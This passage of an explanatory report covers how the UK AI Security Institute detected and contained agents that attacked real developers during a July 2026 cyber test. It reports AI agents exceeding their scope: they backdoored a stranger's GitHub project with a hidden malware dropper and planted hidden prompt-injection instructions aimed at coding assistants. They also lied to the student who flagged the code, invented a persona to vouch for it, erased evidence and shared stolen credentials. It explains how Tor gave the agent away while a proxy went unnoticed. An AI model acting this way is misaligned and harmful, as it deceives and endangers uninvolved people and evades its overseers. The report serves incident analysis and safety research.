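# How the UK AI Security Institute detected and contained the July 2026 Mythos 5 incident

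## What AISI was testing, and under what conditions

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing their hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Nine of the ten agents involved ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and the tenth ran on an OpenAI model. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour, and published a first account a week later. It found no evidence that anyone had come to harm.

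AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach it. It had also switched off the filters that the two companies use to block dangerous hacking requests. Both choices follow from the institute's purpose and how it measures hacking skill.

### The institute

AISI is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its role is to uncover potential risks before they reach the public. Hacking is one of the abilities it tests regularly, because people could use a capable model for cyberattacks.

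Testing of this kind depends on the developers' cooperation. As what it calls a "trusted testing partner", AISI can turn off filters that ordinary customers cannot. The developers benefit too. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that independent testing helps it to check and understand risks before it deploys a model. Because the arrangement gives AISI versions of the models with fewer safeguards than the public ones, how AISI handles them matters a great deal.

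AISI is now overseen by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but the government announced that move only three days before the tests began. AISI had been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, the government said it would split up DSIT's work and move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. Because the announcement was in the future tense, AISI may still have answered to DSIT in practice during the tests. The government's page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* now lists it as having existed until 2026. In October, AISI posted a study of Mythos 5's reasoning by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on its website, where the footer still described AISI as part of DSIT.

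### How a cyber-range test works

The simplest hacking tests for AI models come from a game called capture the flag, in which the player has to find a weakness in a computer system, exploit it, and bring back a piece of data (the "flag") that proves the break-in worked. AISI at first adapted public challenges of this sort, then moved on to building its own. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, explains that it did so because the public challenges were too simple and too unlike real networks to show much about advanced models, and because they poorly represented the defensive monitoring that a real intruder has to get past.

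The replacement is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers set an agent a hacking challenge. AISI's ranges mix several operating systems and have realistic network layouts and defensive software. The agent still has to retrieve a flag, but it may have to take over a series of machines to reach it.

In a typical test, the testers start the simulated network with a flag, a sequence of letters and numbers, somewhere inside it. They start the agent in a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software running on a larger one. The agent receives a written system message that gives it a role and some context, followed by the task. The model then works in a loop. It writes out some reasoning and a command, the surrounding software runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. For example, an agent might scan the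 network, find a machine with an out-of-date program, break into it, and use it to look for the next machine. Throughout the test, the software saves a transcript of the agent's messages, tool use and reasoning for testers to read later.

The instructions also set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 before the incident, explains that each task has a defined scope and a set of rules. The model is supposed to hack, but only inside that scope, and AISI counts anything beyond it as cheating.

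A run is one attempt by one agent at one challenge (AISI's reports also call it a "sample"). In the capture-the-flag test behind *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a run ended when the agent submitted the right flag through a special tool, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Wrong guesses were not penalised. Token limits have grown along with the models, and AISI has allowed up to 50 million tokens a run for its harder capture-the-flag tasks. Budgets of that size leave room for very long runs, and the most serious run in July lasted more than a day.

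### The July exercise

AISI called the exercise a routine evaluation. To compare an existing range with a new one, it ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44.

The two ranges are called DL-v1 and DL-v2. A reader who summarised AISI's technical report in the comments on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) described DL-v2 as the harder one. It was probably also the new one, given the numbering.

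Mythos 5, part of Anthropic's Claude family, was not on general release. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* called it a restricted model, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) contrasts it with "general release models like Fable 5". GPT-5.6 Sol was among OpenAI's most recent models. AISI stated that neither model was commercially available in the configuration it tested.

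According to OpenAI, the instructions gave each agent the role of a security expert playing capture the flag. It had to break into three linked simulated environments and bring back the flag at the end. The instructions listed the range networks in scope and named several systems out of scope. They also encouraged persistence, in a line quoted by the reader on Schneier's site that began "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". In some runs, the instructions mistakenly did not match the range, which made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended.

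The instructions were also incomplete. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it never told them what they could and could not do with the internet connection. It also didn't tell them to avoid social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving the people who run it. AISI said such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to make a model act as people intend. This explanation has some merit, because a human security tester given a list of in-scope networks would normally treat everything else as forbidden, without being told separately not to trick strangers. AISI expected the models to read the list the same way.

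### Why the internet was open and the filters were off

AISI has given two reasons for allowing open internet access. The agents needed to download tools for the task, and AISI wants to know what a model can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Human attackers use the internet to look up how a piece of software works, search for known flaws in it, and download programs that other people have written. An agent without internet access may well do worse than the same model would in a criminal's hands, and for an institute whose job is to warn of danger, underestimating a model's abilities is a worse error than overestimating them.

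Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and reported incidents of its own that summer, also defended giving agents internet access during tests. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* argued that attackers rely on the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic and testers learn less from it about what misuse would look like. But Irregular was defending "controlled" access, which is much narrower than what the agents at AISI had.

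The second choice concerned cyber classifiers, which are filters that the developer runs alongside the model to block dangerous hacking requests or outputs. AISI turns them off to measure the model's maximum capability. When they are on, it is hard to tell whether a run failed because the model lacked the skill to get further or because a filter cut it off. A tester needs to know which it was to judge how bad things could get if someone defeated the filter. Turning the classifiers off leaves in place whatever restraint the developer has trained into the model itself, and AISI was relying on that restraint in July.

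Each decision is easy to defend on its own. An agent without a classifier can attack only the simulation if it is on a closed network, and an agent with internet access and a working classifier has at least one filter between it and the outside world. The July agents had internet access and no classifier. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in that position attacked real targets, but he was surprised that AISI had run them without any network sandboxing.

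AISI says these configuration choices "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations", and Anthropic confirmed that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time (it no longer is). This is only a partial defence, because AISI also wrote in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all of its other evaluations. It knew how to build these controls but did not use them in the tests where it asked models to hack.

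### What the sandbox protected, and what it didn't

The sandbox in this exercise was the virtual machine that separated an agent from AISI's other systems. It protects the tester, so AISI's point that no model escaped, though true, is only limited reassurance. By AISI's account, the sandbox worked in July. The agents explored it, as agents often do, but none tried to break out or to attack AISI.

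Network controls instead limit which outside addresses an agent can contact and what it can send there, for example by allowing downloads from a short list of sites and blocking everything else. They protect everyone other than the tester. The ranges had no such controls, so an agent could send data to outsiders without escaping its sandbox. AISI says there was no sandbox escape and Willison says there was no network sandboxing; both descriptions fit this setup.

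AISI had been thinking about the first kind of protection for some time. Its April 2026 post, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent. The researchers put the agent in a sandbox, cut off outside network access except for the internal relays it needed to reach a language model, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. Domain names in the network settings revealed AISI's name, and a username in another setting was enough to work out an employee's full name. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for its own experiments), from which the agent assembled an accurate history of the institute's research. The researchers then added a layer to hide AISI's internal addresses, but the agent bypassed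 it by connecting directly to outside services and read AISI's name from their security certificates.

In the same post, AISI noted that many of its evaluations need outside services it does not control, such as websites and code repositories, and warned that an agent might send them sensitive information. It also worried that an agent that could tell it was being tested might behave differently, and that emptying the environment would not help, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test. These sensible concerns are nearly all about protecting AISI's secrets and the validity of its results. The post does not mention the risk that an agent might affect the people at the other end of the connection.

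The July post on cheating describes an even closer precedent, from weeks or more before 25 July. In an earlier cyber evaluation, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by writing and running code on an outside service, on the open internet, to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI reported no damage and no leak, though it thought the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. The target was AISI itself, however, and the remedy AISI reported was to secure its own systems further. The post also lists attacks on machines other than the intended target among the common ways of cheating, and every model in the analysis had tried to cheat at least some of the time.

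AISI had evidence that models went out of scope, and some evidence that they would use the internet to do it. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and in August it conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. About a year later Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was succeeding at 73% of them. The old judgement may have been reasonable for models that were too weak at hacking to be likely to do much harm, but it was a poor fit for Mythos 5. By October, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), AISI had adopted a stricter standard that requires the test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

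In July the environment had no such barrier, and AISI had no real-time monitoring to flag or block actions during a run. Its research systems did have general security monitoring, which could detect unusual traffic afterwards.

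## 25 to 28 July: what the agents did before anyone at AISI noticed

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent worked on the DL-v2 range for 34.5 hours, and for nearly all of that time nobody at AISI knew what it was doing. This agent accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI later counted (its term for distinct acts beyond the intended scope of the test). It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by putting malicious code into software that the target uses. The software it chose belonged to a developer who had no connection to AISI or the test.

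### How the agent settled on a stranger's project

Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test*, a post for the security firm Socket, that DL stands for "Doing Life", AISI's name for the two ranges. The agent worked inside a virtual machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools, and no human approved its commands.

It was also one of the agents whose instructions did not match the range. AISI had given agents on DL-v2 the prompt it wrote for DL-v1, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the error put the intended point of entry on the out-of-scope list. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents in some other runs went out of scope despite having the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

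The agent looked for another way in on the public internet. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that closely follows AISI's technical report, describes the steps. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code, for names associated with the fictional network. It found a code repository whose name happened to contain one of the range's theme words. Activity around that repository led it to another developer, whose public email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its DNS cache, a record of recently looked-up internet names. The agent concluded from these two matches that both developers and their projects were part of the exercise.

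Both matches are weak evidence. The agent had found the repository by searching for theme words, so its fit with the theme could not also count as evidence that AISI had put it there, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out. GitHub hosts so many projects that a search for almost any ordinary word will return something. The email match is weak for a similar reason. The domain seems to have belonged to the developer's mail provider, which has other customers, so a lookup of that domain somewhere in the range is very little evidence about any one of them.

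The agent based a plan on this mistake. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it planned to put a back door (a hidden way in) into the second developer's software, wait for an automatic update to carry the altered version onto a machine inside the range, and then take over that machine. But the software had nothing to do with the range, so if the plan had worked on GitHub, the malicious code would have gone out to strangers and the agent would have been no closer to the flag.

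In October, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run from saved summaries, with simulated tools and no internet connection, and asked the model whether the developer was real. It often gave bad reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which the model took for bait planted by the exercise designers. A human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file. The model also cited frequent lookups of GitHub's address from inside the range as evidence that a machine was watching this particular project, but nothing tied the lookups to this developer.

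Another of the agent's arguments started from the reasonable premise that a challenge ought to have a solution. The agent could see no other way in, so it concluded that this had to be the intended route. It also reasoned that the organisers would never send an agent after an uninvolved stranger, so the developer had to be theirs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular because it assumes that the attack on the project was part of the test. The faulty prompt probably made the argument more tempting, though, by ruling out the route that AISI had built. These answers come from later questioning, so they can't show exactly what motivated the agent in July. The October investigations took up the harder question of whether it thought its targets were real.

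The length of the run probably helped the mistake persist. When a transcript outgrows the model's context window, the surrounding software has it replaced with a summary, and the model continues from that. This is called compaction. The summaries from the July run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. The model could therefore take a guess from early in the run as settled fact later on, because it no longer saw how thin the evidence was.

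### The pull request and the campaign around it

Before it proposed any code, the agent researched both developers. It collected their email addresses, confirmed that one address was live, and used the record of past changes to estimate when the second developer, the maintainer of the target project, would be online. It also set up GitHub accounts under false names. While doing so, it tried to connect through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from by relaying it through several computers. Its use of Tor eventually set off AISI's alert.

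The agent then opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse, on a network-scanning program. The change included a working bug fix, which gave the maintainer a legitimate reason to want it, and a hidden "dropper", code that fetches and runs other malicious software. The agent's account told the maintainer in a comment that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge. According to The Hacker News, merging it would have compromised anyone working on the project's code and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installer.

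AISI's illustration of the run, which Willison reproduced on his blog, groups together several further attacks by the agent, all meant to get the change merged.

One was a prompt injection, which is text written so that an AI model reading it will treat it as an instruction. The agent posted what looked like an ordinary bug report on another of the maintainer's projects, with instructions hidden where a coding assistant reading the underlying text would see them but a person looking at the page would not. Gooding reports that the hidden text addressed three assistants by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and told them to download and run a script. The maintainer's public profile mentioned using AI tools, so the agent had some reason to expect an assistant to read the report. The agent also left a message for the next AI agent, posing as an automated bot and claiming that the pull request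 was already approved and only needed to be merged.

The agent also emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers through a legitimate online service. Two of the transfers carried malicious files. In the others, the agent urged the maintainer to merge the change and release a new version. SC Media reports that the agent wanted to capture GitHub credentials so that it could merge the pull request itself. If that had worked, or if an assistant had followed the hidden instructions, the attack might have succeeded whatever the maintainer thought of the code. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files.

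Mythos 5 sometimes held back. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, from the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, highlights a passage in the technical report in which the model stopped itself from attacking PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. This is some evidence that the model's training still restrained it with the filters off, but it isn't very reassuring, because Anthropic had disclosed only the week before that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a different test.

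Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and the run's records show that this model appeared to refuse to continue at one point. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes its output as a statement that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, account compromise or evading security measures. The summary then resumed. AISI took the refusal as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. A fairly simple automated check might have caught such a refusal during the run.

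### Demir's warning and the maintainer's refusal

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request while looking for open-source projects to contribute to. After more than 20 rejections for summer internships, he had decided to build a portfolio, and this project was among several that seemed to need help. He told Reuters the story in August, in an article carried by Carrier Management (2026). AISI's technical report had referred to him only as "PERSON_C".

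Demir posted a warning on the project's page that the pull request contained "a hidden malware dropper". He also found the bug report with the hidden instructions, but the published accounts disagree about the order of events. SC Media reports that he found the bug report while investigating the pull request, whereas Gooding writes that he recognised the bug report as malicious, tested its code, and then warned the maintainer. Demir ran the code inside a container, a sealed-off environment on his computer. This briefly gave the agent control of the container but no credentials.

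The agent falsely replied from its first account that nothing in the pull request downloaded or executed anything. It then used a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program. As "Brandt", the agent claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and it thanked her from the first account for the "independent verification".

A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is the clearest evidence in the run that the agent was trying to deceive someone, since it had no reason to make the two accounts look unrelated unless a reader might otherwise realise they were connected. It doesn't show whether the agent thought that reader was a real person.

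The agent changed the code as well as arguing about it. The Hacker News counts three versions of the malicious part, each replacing the last after someone had called it out. The last version depended on an address inside the range and, according to Chaos Labs, would not have worked anywhere else. The agent also rewrote the history of its proposed changes to remove the evidence, and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It now said the malicious code had been left in by accident from private testing, which contradicted its earlier claim that there was no such code, and it kept pressing the maintainer to merge. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

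Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him check the code, which another Anthropic model had written, and Claude confirmed his suspicion. Until AISI contacted him, he assumed he was arguing with a human hacker because, he said, "it was clearly lying to me".

The maintainer sided with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons". In its August summary, AISI credited a human maintainer who "caught and refused to approve the malicious code", but from Demir's account it seems that he caught it before the maintainer refused to approve it. The maintainer might have spotted the dropper without help, but Reuters could not reach them to ask. The fake endorsement shook Demir's confidence even though he had already found the malware, so a busy maintainer with no warning could easily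 have believed it.

Demir, an outsider, found the malicious code and complained about it publicly, almost certainly before AISI knew about the attack. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July. By then the agent had read his warning, denied it, produced a false witness, and reworked its code and its story, all of which would have been hard to do within an hour.

### Agents that found each other

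AISI ran its agents in separate virtual machines and meant each run to be independent. But all the machines could reach GitHub, and the agents began to find what other agents had left there.

The main source of this material was another Mythos 5 run. By Chaos Labs' count, the run's agent created 145 repositories on GitHub, along with 33 software releases, four organisations (shared accounts for groups of developers) and four gists (short public pages for code or notes). Some of the repositories contained malicious package information, which GitHub's update service, Dependabot, processed automatically, running the agent's code in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub builds these containers to handle untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that the agent had got out of them.

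The agent included an access token in one of the gists. A program can use an access token instead of a password to get into an account, so anyone who found the gist could use the account. Agents in other runs found it, took control of the account and began using one of its repositories as a message board.

The messages were mostly practical. One agent offered to collaborate with any others working on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up. One wrote what The Record calls rules of engagement, with a plea to share any solutions and advice on how to avoid using up the shared allowance of GitHub requests, which is a constraint when several agents are using one account.

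The heading Chaos Labs gave its account of this, "Separate Agents Form a Swarm", overstates what happened. It also fits oddly with the same post's complaint about stories of "super AI swarms". The agents had no common plan when they started. They were working on the same challenge, several of them were copies of the same model, and they had the same public site to search, so it's not very surprising that some of them looked in the same places. Their next actions are harder to put down to coincidence. They used a stranger's credentials and left notes for whoever came next, although nobody had told them that other agents existed or suggested working together.

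The coordination between runs was less new than Gooding suggests in treating it as a notable difference from the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the previous weeks. Risky Bulletin noted the same week that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had also set up a secret message board, where they exchanged exploits and ways to solve their test.

The sharing also undermined AISI's comparison between the two ranges. If an agent can pick up accounts, tools or partial solutions from an earlier run, its result no longer measures what the model can do starting from scratch. Running the agents on separate machines could not prevent this as long as they could all leave things on the open internet.

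GitHub eventually suspended the account, and a Mythos 5 agent appealed, posing as a human. The suspension must have come while the tests were still running, since an agent was still active to appeal it. So GitHub, too, had acted against one of AISI's agents before AISI stopped them, though presumably without knowing that the agent was AISI's.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol run and the tunnel

In a single run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the token that the Mythos 5 agent had exposed and used the associated account. It then registered with outside companies that provide DNS and tunnelling services.

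The test machines could already connect to the internet, which is how the agents reached GitHub. A tunnel also lets outsiders connect from the internet to a program on a private machine. Among the less severe actions that AISI found, SC Media lists opening tunnels from the test environment to make malicious tools available to the internet.

Chaos Labs writes that the Sol agent succeeded in exposing a malicious DNS server from its test machine. According to Risky Bulletin's summary, OpenAI described this only as an attempt to use a public tunnelling service. Even without a sandbox escape, a working tunnel would have let outsiders reach a program running on a government test machine, putting AISI at risk as well as others.

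The Sol agent's behaviour was much milder than that of the main Mythos 5 agent. No published account describes it inventing a person or writing to a developer. It also started with credentials that another agent had left behind, and it's unclear whether it would have gone out of scope without them. Still, it chose to use an account that wasn't its own, and it signed up with the outside services on its own initiative.

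## 28 July: the alert and the first hours

On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring of its research systems flagged data leaving one of the test machines through the Tor network. *When AI Agents Attack* (Stevens, 2026), a post for the security company Darktrace that cites AISI's technical report, describes this monitoring as commercial security software.

### From the alert to the shutdown

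AISI's security team detected the unusual transfers, and within minutes the team running the evaluation began going through its record of the agent's activity. An alert like this could have meant, for example, that an intruder was stealing AISI's research or that an agent was fetching a tool by an odd route. The evaluation team quickly found that the agent had opened a malicious pull request on a real project.

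AISI then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

AISI twice gives a figure of about an hour, counting once from "discovery" and once from the alert. These starting points can't be far apart, because the review began within minutes of the alert. Other accounts based on the technical report also give about an hour, including those by The Record and Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, a post for NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents. Cutting off access to the models may have taken longer, since Pignati writes that AISI had disabled it "by that afternoon". AISI's post mentions this step alongside the others but doesn't give a separate time for it.

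According to SC Media, the suspension covered four models across the whole organisation: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 (another Anthropic model) and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later attributed unsanctioned actions only to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It seems to have chosen the four for their ability rather than for anything it had seen them do, which was sensible because it had looked closely at only one run that morning.

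Later evidence supports including Opus 5. When Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the main July run in a simulation, from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, Opus 5 often continued the attack. But so did Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which aren't on SC Media's list. The models started from a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, so the result doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves. It does suggest that capability rankings were an imperfect guide to which models AISI needed to switch off.

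### Why Tor stood out, and what the monitoring missed

Tor hides where traffic comes from, but not that a machine is using it. Most of the computers where traffic enters the network have publicly listed addresses, so monitoring software can recognise a connection to Tor even though it can't read the encrypted traffic.

The agents had no obvious need for Tor. Their machines could already reach GitHub and most of the rest of the internet directly, and an agent downloading a hacking tool for a legitimate exercise has no reason to hide where the request came from. Risky Bulletin also describes the Tor traffic as strange because the agents had ordinary internet access. Concealment was about the only thing Tor could add here, whereas on a network that blocked outside connections, using it might have been an attempt to get out.

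The agent sought that concealment to get around GitHub's restrictions while registering accounts. AISI's post suggests that Tor worked, but The Hacker News and Pignati, who both give more detail, report that it failed. GitHub responded to the Tor connection with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and the agent couldn't get past it. The agent then switched to a SOCKS proxy, a server that forwards traffic on a user's behalf, and GitHub didn't show it a CAPTCHA.

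If the more detailed version is right, AISI was lucky. The Tor traffic gave the agent away, although using Tor had gained it nothing. The proxy did what the agent needed, and no published account mentions its use triggering an alarm. If the agent had tried the proxy first, it could have created the same false identities and sent the same pull request, and the monitoring might well have missed it.

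The order of events is also a little odd. The agent needed a GitHub account to open a pull request, so it probably first tried to use Tor before the pull request existed. Yet the pull request already existed when the evaluation team looked, soon after the alert. The software may have flagged the first Tor connection only hours later, or a later attempt may have triggered the alert, for example when the agent was creating its second persona. AISI says the detection came "after the fact", which fits both possibilities.

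The rest of the agent's external traffic looked ordinary. Connections to GitHub are encrypted, so a network monitor can usually show when a machine connects and roughly how much data it sends, but not whether it is downloading a scanner or uploading a dropper. The agent's messages to the two developers went out partly through a legitimate file-transfer service, and those connections would have looked much like anyone else's. The 145 repositories that another Mythos 5 agent created and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's tunnel don't seem to have triggered alerts either, although a security team would want to know about a tunnel into a government test machine.

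Stevens concludes that rule-based security tools struggle with such attacks, because creating an account, opening a pull request and sending an email are all legitimate acts, and only the sequence makes them an attack. He recommends the kind of software Darktrace sells, which learns what is normal for each user and device and flags departures from it. He is right about the individual acts, but he goes too far in claiming that no known warning sign would have matched. Tor traffic is a well-known warning sign, and it is how AISI found the agent.

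It is also hard to define normal behaviour for a machine used to attack other machines. Pignati reports that AISI raised a similar difficulty about monitoring agents in real time, because the hacking testers want and the hacking they don't want look alike from the outside. Telling them apart requires knowing which targets are in scope, and seeing the agent's reasoning helps a great deal. A network alert includes neither. The 28 July alert identified the machine to investigate, and the team had to learn the rest from the record of the run.

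### How long the agents went unnoticed

AISI says the unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July and the alert came on the morning of the 28th, but it does not give an hour for the first action or the alert. The first action therefore came between two and three and a half days before the alert. *Incident 1633*, in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, dates the start of the activity to 26 July, which would make the gap a day shorter. AISI holds the transcripts, so its date is the better one.

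25 July was a Saturday, which may partly explain why nobody looked at the agents' work for the first two days. But nobody noticed the agents on Monday the 27th either, although it was an ordinary working day.

The malicious pull request went unnoticed for less time. The run that produced it lasted 34.5 hours and was probably still going when AISI shut everything down. If so, it began late on Sunday or in the early hours of Monday, which may explain the database's date of 26 July. The agent had to search GitHub, choose a target, research two developers and get an account before it could propose any code, so the pull request must have been open for well under a day and a half when the alert came.

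The delay was probably at least several hours. The agent had time to replace its malicious code twice after people objected to it, and Stevens puts the work on the three versions at "a matter of hours". The technical report's timeline, which Willison reproduced, includes the opening of the pull request and Demir's public warning but doesn't give the hour of either, so a closer estimate isn't possible.

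Demir, the student who found the malware, almost certainly posted his warning before the alert, because the agent's long response to him is unlikely to have fit within the hour between the alert and the shutdown.

The time difference also suggests that Demir posted the warning on Monday, some hours before anyone at AISI had reason to look. Nine in the morning in London is three in the morning in Dallas, where he studies. This assumes he was in Texas and keeping normal hours in the last week of July, when Carrier Management's Reuters story places the episode.

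An outsider, Demir, spotted the attack first. AISI wrote in August that it had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures", which is true in the sense that nobody tipped it off. Nobody could easily have done so, because the agent was using invented names, nothing on the project's page connected it to a government laboratory, and Demir believed he was dealing with a human criminal. His warning could protect the maintainer, but it could not reach the people who could turn the agent off. GitHub was in a similar position when it suspended the account that several other agents had been sharing.

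Without the Tor alert, AISI would probably have learned of the incident when someone read the transcripts, or when GitHub or one of the developers traced the activity back to AISI. Either might have taken much longer.

The last interval, from alert to containment, was under an hour. AISI's post mentions it in the opening paragraphs, and it reflects well on the staff working that morning. But it was only a small part of the time the agents were loose. Responding twice as fast would have saved half an hour at most, while checking the transcripts daily might have saved a day or more. Risky Bulletin's complaint that AISI realised "way too late" is fair about the detection, though not about the response. AISI largely concedes this, accepting that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

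### What "contained" covered

AISI stopped all the runs, so no agent could take another step. It didn't yet know how many runs had gone out of scope. It had found one pull request in one run, and it found the actions in nine other runs only over the following hours and days, as it worked through all 122. If AISI had stopped only the run behind the alert, some of the other agents could have kept using other people's services while it investigated.

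Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections while keeping its contents, so that investigators can examine it. This would also have cut off any tunnel the GPT-5.6 Sol agent had left open and any program on the test machines that was waiting for infected computers to call in.

Some of the malicious code didn't depend on those machines, however. According to Stevens's summary of the technical report, the first of the three versions tried to install software that would take orders from a server the agent controlled. If that failed, it used publicly hosted scripts that fetched and ran new commands every 60 seconds. The second loaded a web page that the agent had published through GitHub's hosting service, and it changed the computer's settings so that the code would run again after a reboot. If a developer or user had installed either version, AISI's shutdown would not have removed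 it from their machine. The scripts and the web page would also have stayed online until someone took them down.

The agents could fairly be described as contained after the first hour, but some of what they had left behind was still online or in people's inboxes. The bug report with hidden instructions was particularly worrying because a coding assistant could have found it at any time and acted on it, even though the agents had stopped. AISI couldn't recall the emails and file transfers that had already gone out. The false accounts also remained, and some of the repositories, software releases and shared pages that Chaos Labs lists may still have been public.

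AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub then worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had interacted with. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, summarising AISI's description of the incident, says that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, but GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended multiple fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

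According to SC Media, AISI also contacted the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI could offer people who had received the emails little more than a warning. It wrote that it had also contacted "other affected parties" but didn't name them. Likely candidates are the file-transfer service and the companies with which the GPT-5.6 Sol agent had registered. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking, but got no immediate reply.

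AISI has given the hour of the shutdown but not the date of the clean-up. It wrote only that it notified GitHub before publishing its post on 4 August, so the hidden instructions and other material could have stayed up for between a few hours and about a week after the agents stopped. The date would help in judging the response because, until the clean-up, the remaining risk came almost entirely from material that AISI could not delete by itself.

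The clean-up also removed much of the evidence that outsiders could have checked. In August, Reuters relied on archived copies of the GitHub messages and on emails from the time to confirm Demir's story. AISI's transcripts are now the fullest record. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic have been able to study them unredacted, and by October AISI was also sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

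## Counting the unsanctioned actions: 19 in 10 of 122 runs

From those transcripts, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them in nine runs, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took the other two in one run. AISI found none in the runs of the other five models, which it did not name, according to iTnews.

The count is good evidence that Mythos 5 often went out of scope in this test, in about one run in five. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in other settings, or even in a repeat of the same test.

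### How AISI reviewed the runs

In a 2025 post about analysing transcripts, AISI wrote that each contains the equivalent of dozens of pages of text. The July runs produced more than 212,000 messages, according to Pignati and to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security company NSFOCUS. That is an average of about 1,700 messages a run.

AISI says it combined automated scanning with manual analysis by experts. It seems likely that software scanned the full text and people read the passages it flagged, with enough of the surrounding run to understand them. Pignati writes that researchers manually reviewed all 122 runs, which sounds as if people read everything. A large enough team could have done that, but at ten seconds a message it would have taken almost 600 hours, and AISI published its count a week after the alert.

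AISI was well prepared for this work. It had analysed almost 6,400 transcripts for the 2025 post, and its blog lists an early 2026 guide to Inspect Scout, AISI's open-source tool for analysing transcripts.

The actions this method catches should be real, because the tool calls are the agent's actual commands. If an agent registered a false account, the transcript shows it, whatever the agent wrote about it. Missed cases are the bigger worry. An expert may never have looked at actions the scanner passed over, so the count of 19 is best read as a minimum.

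Anthropic's October assessment goes through all nine transcripts and gives the same figure of nine Mythos 5 runs. This helps confirm that the nine belong in the count, but it is weaker evidence about the 34 Mythos 5 runs in which AISI had found nothing.

### What AISI counted as one action

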